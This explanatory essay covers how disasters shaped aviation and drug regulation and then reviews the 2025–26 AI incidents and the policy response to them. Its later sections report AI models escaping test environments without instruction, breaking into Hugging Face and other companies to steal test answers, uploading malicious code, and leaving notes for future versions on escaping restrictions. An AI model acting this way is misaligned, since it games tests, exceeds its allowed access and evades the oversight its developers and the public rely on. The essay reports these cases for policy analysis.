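On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both had been flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to spot and avoid each other. Congress paid for more radar and controllers but left control of the airspace divided between civil and military authorities. In the spring of 1958 military jets hit two more airliners, killing another 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the second of these collisions, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August, two years after the Grand Canyon collision. The act created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and gave it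 control of the airspace. A presidential adviser had recommended such an agency the year before, so Monroney had a proposal ready.

### Certification, investigation and reporting

A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified its design. Since the 1980s the FAA has expected each possible failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on past accidents. Airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they divided that rate by 100 to get one per billion hours for each.

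Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both systems, or if the engineers overlook a way the aircraft can fail.

The NTSB investigates aircraft crashes. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent with a 1974 law. Like the Chemical Safety Board, it can only recommend changes. The FAA must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. Because the NTSB is independent, it is free to criticise the FAA, and it often does.

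A crash in December 1974 led to a third part of the system. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The nuclear industry made the same mistake a few years later, when nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

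In 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has since received more than two million reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations they report within ten days. NASA has no power to punish anyone, so people have less to fear from telling it the truth. The system depends on sparing people embarrassment, unlike public disclosure rules such as those for chemicals, which work by embarrassing companies.

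### Fatality rates and traffic

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one departure in 25,000 in the United States and Canada ended in a fatal crash in 1959. It puts the recent odds in the United States and European Union at about one in 29 million, and attributes this more than thousandfold improvement to increasingly strict regulation. The comparison probably overstates the effect of regulation, because the 1959 figure seems to cover only jets, which had just entered service and made so few flights that a handful of crashes produced a very high rate.

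Later figures are more reliable and still show a large fall in risk. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight, worldwide, fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the old level of risk, nearly 13,000 of the 2019 passengers would have died, equivalent to a crash killing 150 people about every four days. So many people would probably not have kept flying at that level of risk.

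Regulation is only one reason for this. Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and weather forecasts and navigation have improved. But regulators often made airlines adopt better equipment sooner than they otherwise would have. For example, after a collision over a Los Angeles suburb killed 82 people in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots of nearby aircraft.

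Flying also kept getting safer after airlines began to compete on price. Until 1978 the American government controlled air fares, so airlines could pass on the cost of safety much as electricity companies could. When Congress ended those controls, many people feared that airlines would neglect maintenance, but the accident rate kept falling. Competition therefore doesn't have to make an industry less safe if a regulator holds every competitor to the same rules.

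Some rules made after crashes have been poorly matched to the causes. In February 2009 a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after its captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning. The victims' families lobbied hard, and in 2010 Congress passed a law that raised the experience required of most new airline co-pilots from 250 flight hours to 1,500. Both pilots of the crashed plane had more than 1,500 hours. The same law also led to better training on stalls and stricter limits on pilots' working hours, which had more to do with the accident.

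### The Hindenburg and ValuJet

One kind of passenger aircraft, the airship, went out of use after its most famous disaster. On 6 May 1937 the German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, killing 35 of the 97 people on board and one man on the ground. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire, and a radio reporter's anguished commentary aired the next day. The *Graf Zeppelin*, the only other airship then in regular passenger service, had flown more than a million miles without injuring a passenger, but it stopped carrying passengers that month.

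Engineers knew that airships would be safer filled with helium, which doesn't burn, than with hydrogen, which the *Hindenburg* used. But the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and refused to sell it to Germany after the Nazis annexed Austria in 1938. Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane in 1939, much faster than an airship could. With only two airships in service and aeroplanes about to replace them, nobody had much reason to save the business, which the *Hindenburg* fire probably ended a few years early.

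The American airline ValuJet gave up its name after a crash, but the wider industry was hardly affected. On 11 May 1996 one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators, which get very hot when triggered, without fitting their safety caps, and ValuJet had loaded them as cargo. The Secretary of Transportation, Federico Peña, assured the public that the airline was safe, but five weeks after the crash it stopped flying under pressure from the FAA.

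ValuJet resumed flights that autumn, but its reputation did not recover. In 1997 it bought a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. Passengers who were afraid of ValuJet could book with another airline instead of giving up flying.

The crash also led to useful reforms. After a fire in 1988, the NTSB had asked for smoke detectors and fire suppression in such cargo holds. The FAA had refused because of the cost, but after the crash it required both. Congress also removed the FAA's legal duty to promote air travel, which had created a conflict of interest similar to the one Japan left in place at its nuclear regulator until after Fukushima.

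### How the rules decayed before the 737 MAX crashes

The worst recent failure of aircraft certification came from work that the FAA had delegated to the manufacturer, Boeing. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and the pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS. In October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it hit the sea off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way in March 2019, bringing the total killed to 346.

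The FAA had always let some of a manufacturer's employees check work on its behalf, since it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. It delegated more over the years, and by Brundage and colleagues' account, Boeing was eventually certifying 96% of the MAX's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure" from managers, and 29% feared the consequences of raising a safety concern. Three weeks before the first crash, President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate still more.

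The long period without disasters probably made this easier. Since 2009, no accident on a large American passenger airline had killed more than one person, so the checks looked like an expensive formality. Boeing was also in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus.

In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the plane might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, and most other countries followed before the FAA did.

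The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion in compensation, fines and other direct costs. Boeing also lost many orders and dismissed its chief executive. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which limited self-certification of critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection. Boeing survived, partly because Airbus, the only other major supplier of large jets, could not have filled all the orders.

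Congress soon weakened the new law. The law had required new aircraft to have a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, but Congress waived this requirement for two versions of the MAX that would have missed the deadline. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA then capped Boeing's production, but in September 2025 it gave back some of the company's power to certify finished aircraft. That may have been reasonable if Boeing had improved, but the FAA had given the company more power for similar reasons before 2018.

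### The 2025 collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The next day President Trump suggested, without evidence, that diversity policies at the FAA were partly to blame. The NTSB investigated for a year and mostly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to the path of landing aircraft.

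The FAA had plenty of warning in its own data, but nobody had acted on it. Between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically more than 15,000 times near the airport.

The easiest remedy was to restrict helicopters near the airport, which the FAA did within days. In March 2025, after an urgent NTSB recommendation, it permanently closed the dangerous stretch of the route. In July Congress provided $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control.

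A proposal to require airliners to carry equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft met more resistance. The NTSB had first recommended it in 2008, and the Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, in a bill that also limited when military aircraft could fly without broadcasting their position. In February 2026 the bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure in the House, after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The same split between civil and military flying had delayed reform after the Grand Canyon collision 70 years earlier.

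### The deaths that changed one clause of a drug law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its pharmacist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts the deaths at 105. No law required the company to test whether the product was poisonous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label wrongly called it an "elixir", which means a solution containing alcohol.

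In June 1938 President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. This looks like a simple case of a disaster causing a law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls this kind of explanation the "tragedy narrative" and notes that it has become common among scholars of regulation.

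The legal scholar David Cavers, who helped draft the original bill, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the campaign for it had begun in 1933 and that there was seldom much doubt Congress would pass some law. The fight was over how strong it would be. Senator Royal Copeland, who had also led the inquiry into the 1935 plane crash, sponsored the bill for five years against opposition from makers of medicines, food and cosmetics. Newspapers, which earned a lot from medicine advertisements, mostly ignored it.

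Cavers writes that the deaths led directly to one important addition to the bill, the clause on new drugs. Even if Congress had passed an earlier version, the company could still have sold its product. The drafters' task in 1933 had been to improve the existing system, in which the FDA mostly acted after someone had broken the law. Looking back, Cavers concluded that Congress would not have accepted a general licensing system. After the deaths, the Senate passed without debate Copeland's separate bill for approving new drugs.

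The deaths gave reformers little help with the rest of the law. In the same months, the reformers lost control of drug advertising to the weaker Federal Trade Commission. Apple growers, who wanted to keep using sprays containing lead and arsenic, won a provision that made the new rules easier to challenge in court. Congress most readily closed the gap in the law that the poisoned medicine had made obvious.

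The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the FDA more of the credit. Asterisk, a magazine that reviewed his later history of the agency, summarises his argument that the FDA and its allies in Congress used the crisis to get powers they already wanted. The deaths drew little coverage at first, partly because most victims were Black men. Public sympathy grew after an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl. But Carpenter also told WNYC Studios, in *The Life and Times of the FDA*, that the disaster did more than anything else to bring about approval before sale. Without the deaths, Congress would probably still have passed a drug law at about that time, but not one that required such approval.

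### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe, when their mothers took it early in pregnancy. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it because she thought the tests were inadequate. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the drug still reached about 20,000 American patients through doctors who were supposedly running trials, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken it. Doctors had no legal duty to tell their patients that the drug was experimental.

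Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug reform, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which presented her as a heroine. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls the story a "carefully timed leak". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the law in October. The disaster had mostly happened abroad, and Kelsey had largely prevented it in the United States, but it was enough to get the law passed because Kefauver already had a bill.

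The law only partly fitted the disaster. It addressed what had gone wrong by requiring companies to get permission before testing drugs on people, and by ending a system in which a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within a limited time. But it also required proof that a drug worked, although nobody had doubted that thalidomide was an effective sedative. According to the Cato Institute (2024), the company that applied to sell thalidomide in the United States didn't know about the birth defects when it applied, and withdrew the application once the danger became clear. That is a fair defence of the company's motives, but if Kelsey had approved the drug promptly, many more American women would have taken it before anyone discovered the danger.

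### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

Proving that a drug works takes time and money. Seidman reports that the company Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages about a new product in 1938, 430 about another in 1958 and more than 72,000 about an anaesthetic in 1968. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had reduced the number of new drugs from about 41 a year to 16.

Peltzman also tried to measure whether the law had saved patients money. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had led doctors to buy useless drugs, demand for a new drug should fall as they learned the truth. He compared demand soon after a drug went on sale with demand four years later and found little difference, even before 1962, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little on useless drugs. He put the law's benefit at about $100 million a year. He estimated that the loss of new drugs and information cost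 $300–400 million a year and weaker competition another $50 million, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

The test is valid only if doctors find out fairly quickly when a drug doesn't work. Seidman explains that they may not. Most patients get better or worse for many reasons, so a doctor can't learn much without a large controlled experiment. Steady demand could therefore mean that doctors kept prescribing useless drugs. The FDA had experts review about 3,400 products it had approved before 1962 and eventually judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective, which suggests that Peltzman's figure for the benefit was much too low.

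Government officials had weaker replies. At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA argued that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, a decline Peltzman had tried to allow for. It also said the number of really important new drugs had hardly changed, but it decided for itself which ones were important. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug Americans lacked. Peltzman named two heart drugs sold in Britain, including practolol. Within a few years, doctors found that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker largely withdrew it.

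That was only one drug, and the delays were real. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the medicines available in the United States and Britain and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being stricter. The FDA took him more seriously than it took Peltzman because he discussed particular drugs. The agency had approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. By 1974, Wardell thought the agency had improved markedly.

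Regulators have a strong incentive to be too cautious, because patients harmed by a bad drug can testify before Congress, while those who died waiting for a good one usually never knew it existed. The FDA's commissioner complained in the 1970s that Congress had never held a hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug. Pressure for faster approval grew in the 1980s, when people with AIDS and cancer knew which drugs they wanted and campaigned for them. The FDA created faster routes to approval, and companies began paying fees for reviews in 1992. According to a review in Asterisk by a former FDA employee, the agency has recently reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator in the world.

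*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, which supports Peltzman's point about the harm caused by delay. Mulligan also argues that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unproven remedies that the FDA doesn't control. But the vaccines went through large controlled trials, so their success is a better argument for quick reviews than for dropping the requirement to show that a drug works.

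The 1962 law probably delayed some valuable drugs, especially in its first decade, though Peltzman probably overstated the net loss. The industry kept growing under the law. Drug companies could charge high prices for patented medicines, and doctors had more reason to trust a product that had passed a demanding test.

### What a paper on AI auditing takes from this history

Brundage and colleagues cite the Grand Canyon collision and the two drug disasters as cases in which an industry accepted serious outside checks only after people had died. They want AI developers to accept such checks without "catastrophe as a necessary catalyst". They propose that independent auditors see confidential information about a company's models, security and decision-making. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the best current practice, and the highest requires audits thorough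 enough to rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

The paper uses the 737 MAX as its main warning and concludes that a developer shouldn't certify itself, and that an auditor without its own expertise may become a "rubber stamp". It favors using mostly private auditors, under government supervision, because public agencies struggle to match private salaries. This might solve the FAA's shortage of engineers, but it could create another conflict of interest if developers chose and paid their auditors. The paper acknowledges this danger and cites Enron, the energy company whose accountants missed an enormous fraud while earning large fees from the company.

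An auditor would also have less power than the FAA or the FDA, because it could criticise a model but not keep it off the market. Brundage and colleagues expect customers, insurers and governments to put pressure on developers. The 1926 law is an encouraging precedent, since aviation companies wanted outside checks when they thought customers would stay away without them. AI developers have less reason to ask for such checks while customers keep buying their products without them.

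## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 have led to

In December 2026 six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, although no catastrophe had forced them to. That summer, several developers had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. None of the break-ins is known to have injured anyone. They are a small-scale test of the three views about disasters, though people who expect strict rules or a halt are thinking of much worse events.

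### Incidents that drew little response

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in several successful intrusions. The tool did 80% to 90% of the work. The story reached front pages, but most people had forgotten it by the new year. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Washington's strongest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

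In a more damaging case, someone used Claude and ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026 to attack nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The stolen records included those of government employees and victims of domestic violence. In May the security company Dragos reported that Claude had also helped hackers break into a large Mexican water utility. According to Dragos, Claude identified the systems that run the utility's physical equipment as a target, though the hackers had shown no earlier interest in them.

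Two events in 2026 got even less attention. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had got out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described what may be the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish.

Mythos changed American policy that spring because of its abilities, not its escape. The Trump administration had taken office intending to dismantle what little AI regulation existed. Kahn and Forlini report that this attitude shifted markedly after Mythos alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. Newsday reported that in early June the president signed an order that lets the government, with the developer's agreement, examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The export controls that briefly took two Anthropic models off the market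 came later that month. They were the government's firmest action against a model in 2026, and they came before the July incident, following evidence of what models could do rather than an accident.

### The July incident and the disclosures that followed

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI said the attackers were its own models. It had been testing their hacking skills with the usual safeguards removed, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue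 and hacked startup*.

The harm was small. The models reached some internal data and login credentials. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials, fixed the weaknesses and told the police, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). But the models were loose on the internet for about four days, and OpenAI appears to have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's announcement.

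Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside reports by two independent research firms. OpenAI's models had also broken into the company's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported signs of trouble well before the attack. An employee had already told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, pointed out that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those confined to their own systems. The public may therefore know of only a small share of incidents.

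Similar incidents at other companies soon came to light. Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had broken into outside companies. These were less alarming in one respect, because an outside contractor had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's had found their own way out. Even so, one of the Claude models uploaded malicious code to a public software repository. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Meta reported a break-in on 6 August, and Axios's *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reported a similar incident at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

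Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and its own break-ins might otherwise have stayed unknown. This gives some support to Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who expected a warning shot to affect companies more than governments. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

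### The official response

American officials reacted within days, but many of the measures now in place or under discussion are older than the incident.

| Date | Measure | Legal force | New after the July incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's AI safety law takes effect | Binding | No |
| Early June | Executive order on testing models before release | Voluntary for developers | No |
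| June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, but lifted within weeks | No |
| 25 June | AI Incident Reporting Act introduced in the House | Proposal | No |
| July | Illinois governor signs a law requiring audits | Binding, with audits from 2028 | No, already under way |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Proposal | Partly, drawn from a June draft |
| By 6 August | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | Proposal | Yes |
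| 3 August | Letters to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general and the leaders of a House subcommittee | Demands for evidence and a briefing | Yes |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | Yes, though similar plans existed |
| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding demand for documents | Investigation began in the summer |
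| 3 December | Companies accept dates for auditors and internal controls | Voluntary | Carries out the accord |
| 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws take effect | Binding | No |

The two letters of 3 August came from officials acting independently. The leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to brief them on how the company secures its tests. The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, accused OpenAI of lacking "reasonable controls or oversight" and demanded that it preserve all relevant data. They cited a report that an OpenAI agent had left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's restrictions.

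The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, according to Axios. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but doesn't require it to make anything safer. The FTC could still impose requirements at the end of a case, and Anthropic has warned that the investigation might force changes to its models. The investigation relies on an existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so Congress didn't have to act first.

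### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act came closest to a general safety law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) explains that they could move so quickly because they took the bill from a broader draft. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

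The bill would require developers to manage risks, undergo audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. It would also let the government suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer used it only internally. That would fill the gap Peter Wallich pointed out in most existing rules.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act a month before the incident became public. That bill would give developers seven days to report a dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the worst cases. Lieu's office describes both bills in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time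 for a kill switch* (2026).

A duty to report is of little use if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, and OpenAI apparently hadn't. CNAS therefore wants developers to report on their monitoring systems too. It also wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing advanced AI. The center has about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart has about $88 million. On 25 June a House committee approved a bill to give the American center a permanent legal basis, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

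Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House had found time the day before to vote for a separate bill about charging data centres for the power they need.

The Senate did no better. In mid-September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between the parties. A day later, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. By the end of the month the talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan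 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, although two of his other bills passed (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

In September the FRONTIER Act was still in the committees that had received it in July, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan. All these bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to introduce them again and repeat the committee stage.

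### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed what he called an agreement to "self-police". The White House meeting was meant to calm Americans' fears about AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

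It is hard to say how much the July incident contributed to the accord. The White House had already been reviewing a plan for industry self-regulation before OpenAI admitted responsibility, but the incident and the disclosures after it probably made the companies more willing to sign.

The accord's commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The task force had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). By 31 December, each company is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

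One part of the accord addresses almost exactly what went wrong in the July incident. The White House said the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The AI labs' plan to hire safety auditors is weak on enforcement. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and wait years for a report. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has criticised similar proposals because auditors paid by developers have a reason to be lenient. He suggests compulsory insurance instead, though insurers have lately been moving away from covering AI risks.

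Even the June order is hard to assess from outside. A White House official said that agencies had finished the framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline, but the government did not publish it. In September a coalition of groups asked for its release so that Congress could use it to write a law (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) found that the White House had shown little interest in the growing calls for regulation.

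### The state laws

For now, most binding American rules on frontier developers come from three states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

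These laws were also made without a disaster, but they are fairly mild. New York can fine a first violation at most $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. California's law, as passed in 2025, counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. An incident like the one in July could therefore fall outside the law's main definition.

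These laws may also be difficult to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Because the law holds companies to their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to word those frameworks vaguely.

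### Looking for a backlash

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the July incident, and their views don't seem to have changed much since. In a June survey cited by the Center for AI Safety, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said it was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. The wording of the question may have differed between the two surveys, which could hide a small shift. A drop in support as steep as the one for nuclear power around the time of Three Mile Island would be harder to miss.

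In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Politicians could draw on this widespread concern after a worse event.

The most visible protests concerned data centres. On 18 July, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, people in 42 states held 142 protests, which a conservative group, Humans First, coordinated. Residents' complaints included higher electricity bills, noise, air pollution and heavy water use. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to large new data centres. If other states did the same, they could slow the industry without mentioning AI safety, much as emergency planning gave local politicians a way to stop the Shoreham reactor.

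OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August. It attributed the delay to internal tests that had found "critical" hacking abilities it couldn't yet contain, rather than to the scandal that came before. The delay was short, and by November the company had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Jake Williams, a security researcher, had asked in July why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again, but the companies kept finding customers.

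The incidents did not deter investors either. On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. It had already disclosed four break-ins by its own models and warned buyers at length about the risks. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, Fortune reported. Investors would hardly have paid that much if they had expected a government or the public to shut the industry down soon, though some may have thought the possible profits worth the risk.

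Character.AI, a well-known maker of companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, according to Futurism. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the company says the service will continue. This is a shutdown at the lowest level, and only a partial one, because the product may well outlive the company, as many of Union Carbide's did. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with the July incident. The lawsuits may not have been its only cause, but the case suggests that a few deaths blamed on a specific company can damage it more than a break-in that hurts nobody.

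### Why people noticed July

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* attributes much of the difference in attention between the July incident and earlier events to how the AI companies presented the July incident. Anthropic had mentioned Mythos's escape deep in a 244-page document. The details of the Mexican breach came from lesser-known security firms, and only a few specialist outlets covered the automated ransomware attack. The July incident also made a good story because it resembled science fiction.

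This explanation does not fit the Chinese hacking campaign of November 2025 well. Anthropic announced the campaign prominently and it reached front pages, yet Washington did very little. Whether officials could blame someone other than the developer may have mattered more. People had directed the hacking in November and in Mexico, so officials could blame criminals or a foreign government. Nobody had directed OpenAI's models, which left an American company with a famous chief executive to answer for them, and the attorneys general wrote to it.

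The July incident also followed several earlier alarms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the incident might not have prompted regulation by itself, but that it came only a few months after Mythos. If he is right, the incidents that seemed to have no effect had prepared officials for the next one. That is hard to prove, but it fits how quickly members of Congress produced their bills.

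Many security professionals thought the alarm was exaggerated. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that one of his firm's agents had broken out of its intended limits in 2019, and he accused the AI companies of "fear-mongering". The specialists were surprised, however, that large laboratories had no internal controls to catch such a breakout as it happened. If Antani is right that the problem is old, the companies had even less excuse for missing it.

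### What an almost harmless incident can show

The lack of a federal law or a shutdown is only weak evidence against the view that a large disaster would lead to either. The executive in Russell's story expected no intervention before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that is roughly what has happened. The record does weaken the more modest claim, which some security experts made to Kahn and Forlini, that a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough pressure to make policymakers act. The events of July have not yet made Congress do so.

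Three Mile Island also did little physical harm, so limited damage can't fully explain the contrast. But the reactor accident went on for days and more than 100,000 people left their homes out of fear, whereas the July incident was over before the public heard about it. President Carter also appointed an independent commission within weeks, while much of what people know about the July incident comes from the company responsible.

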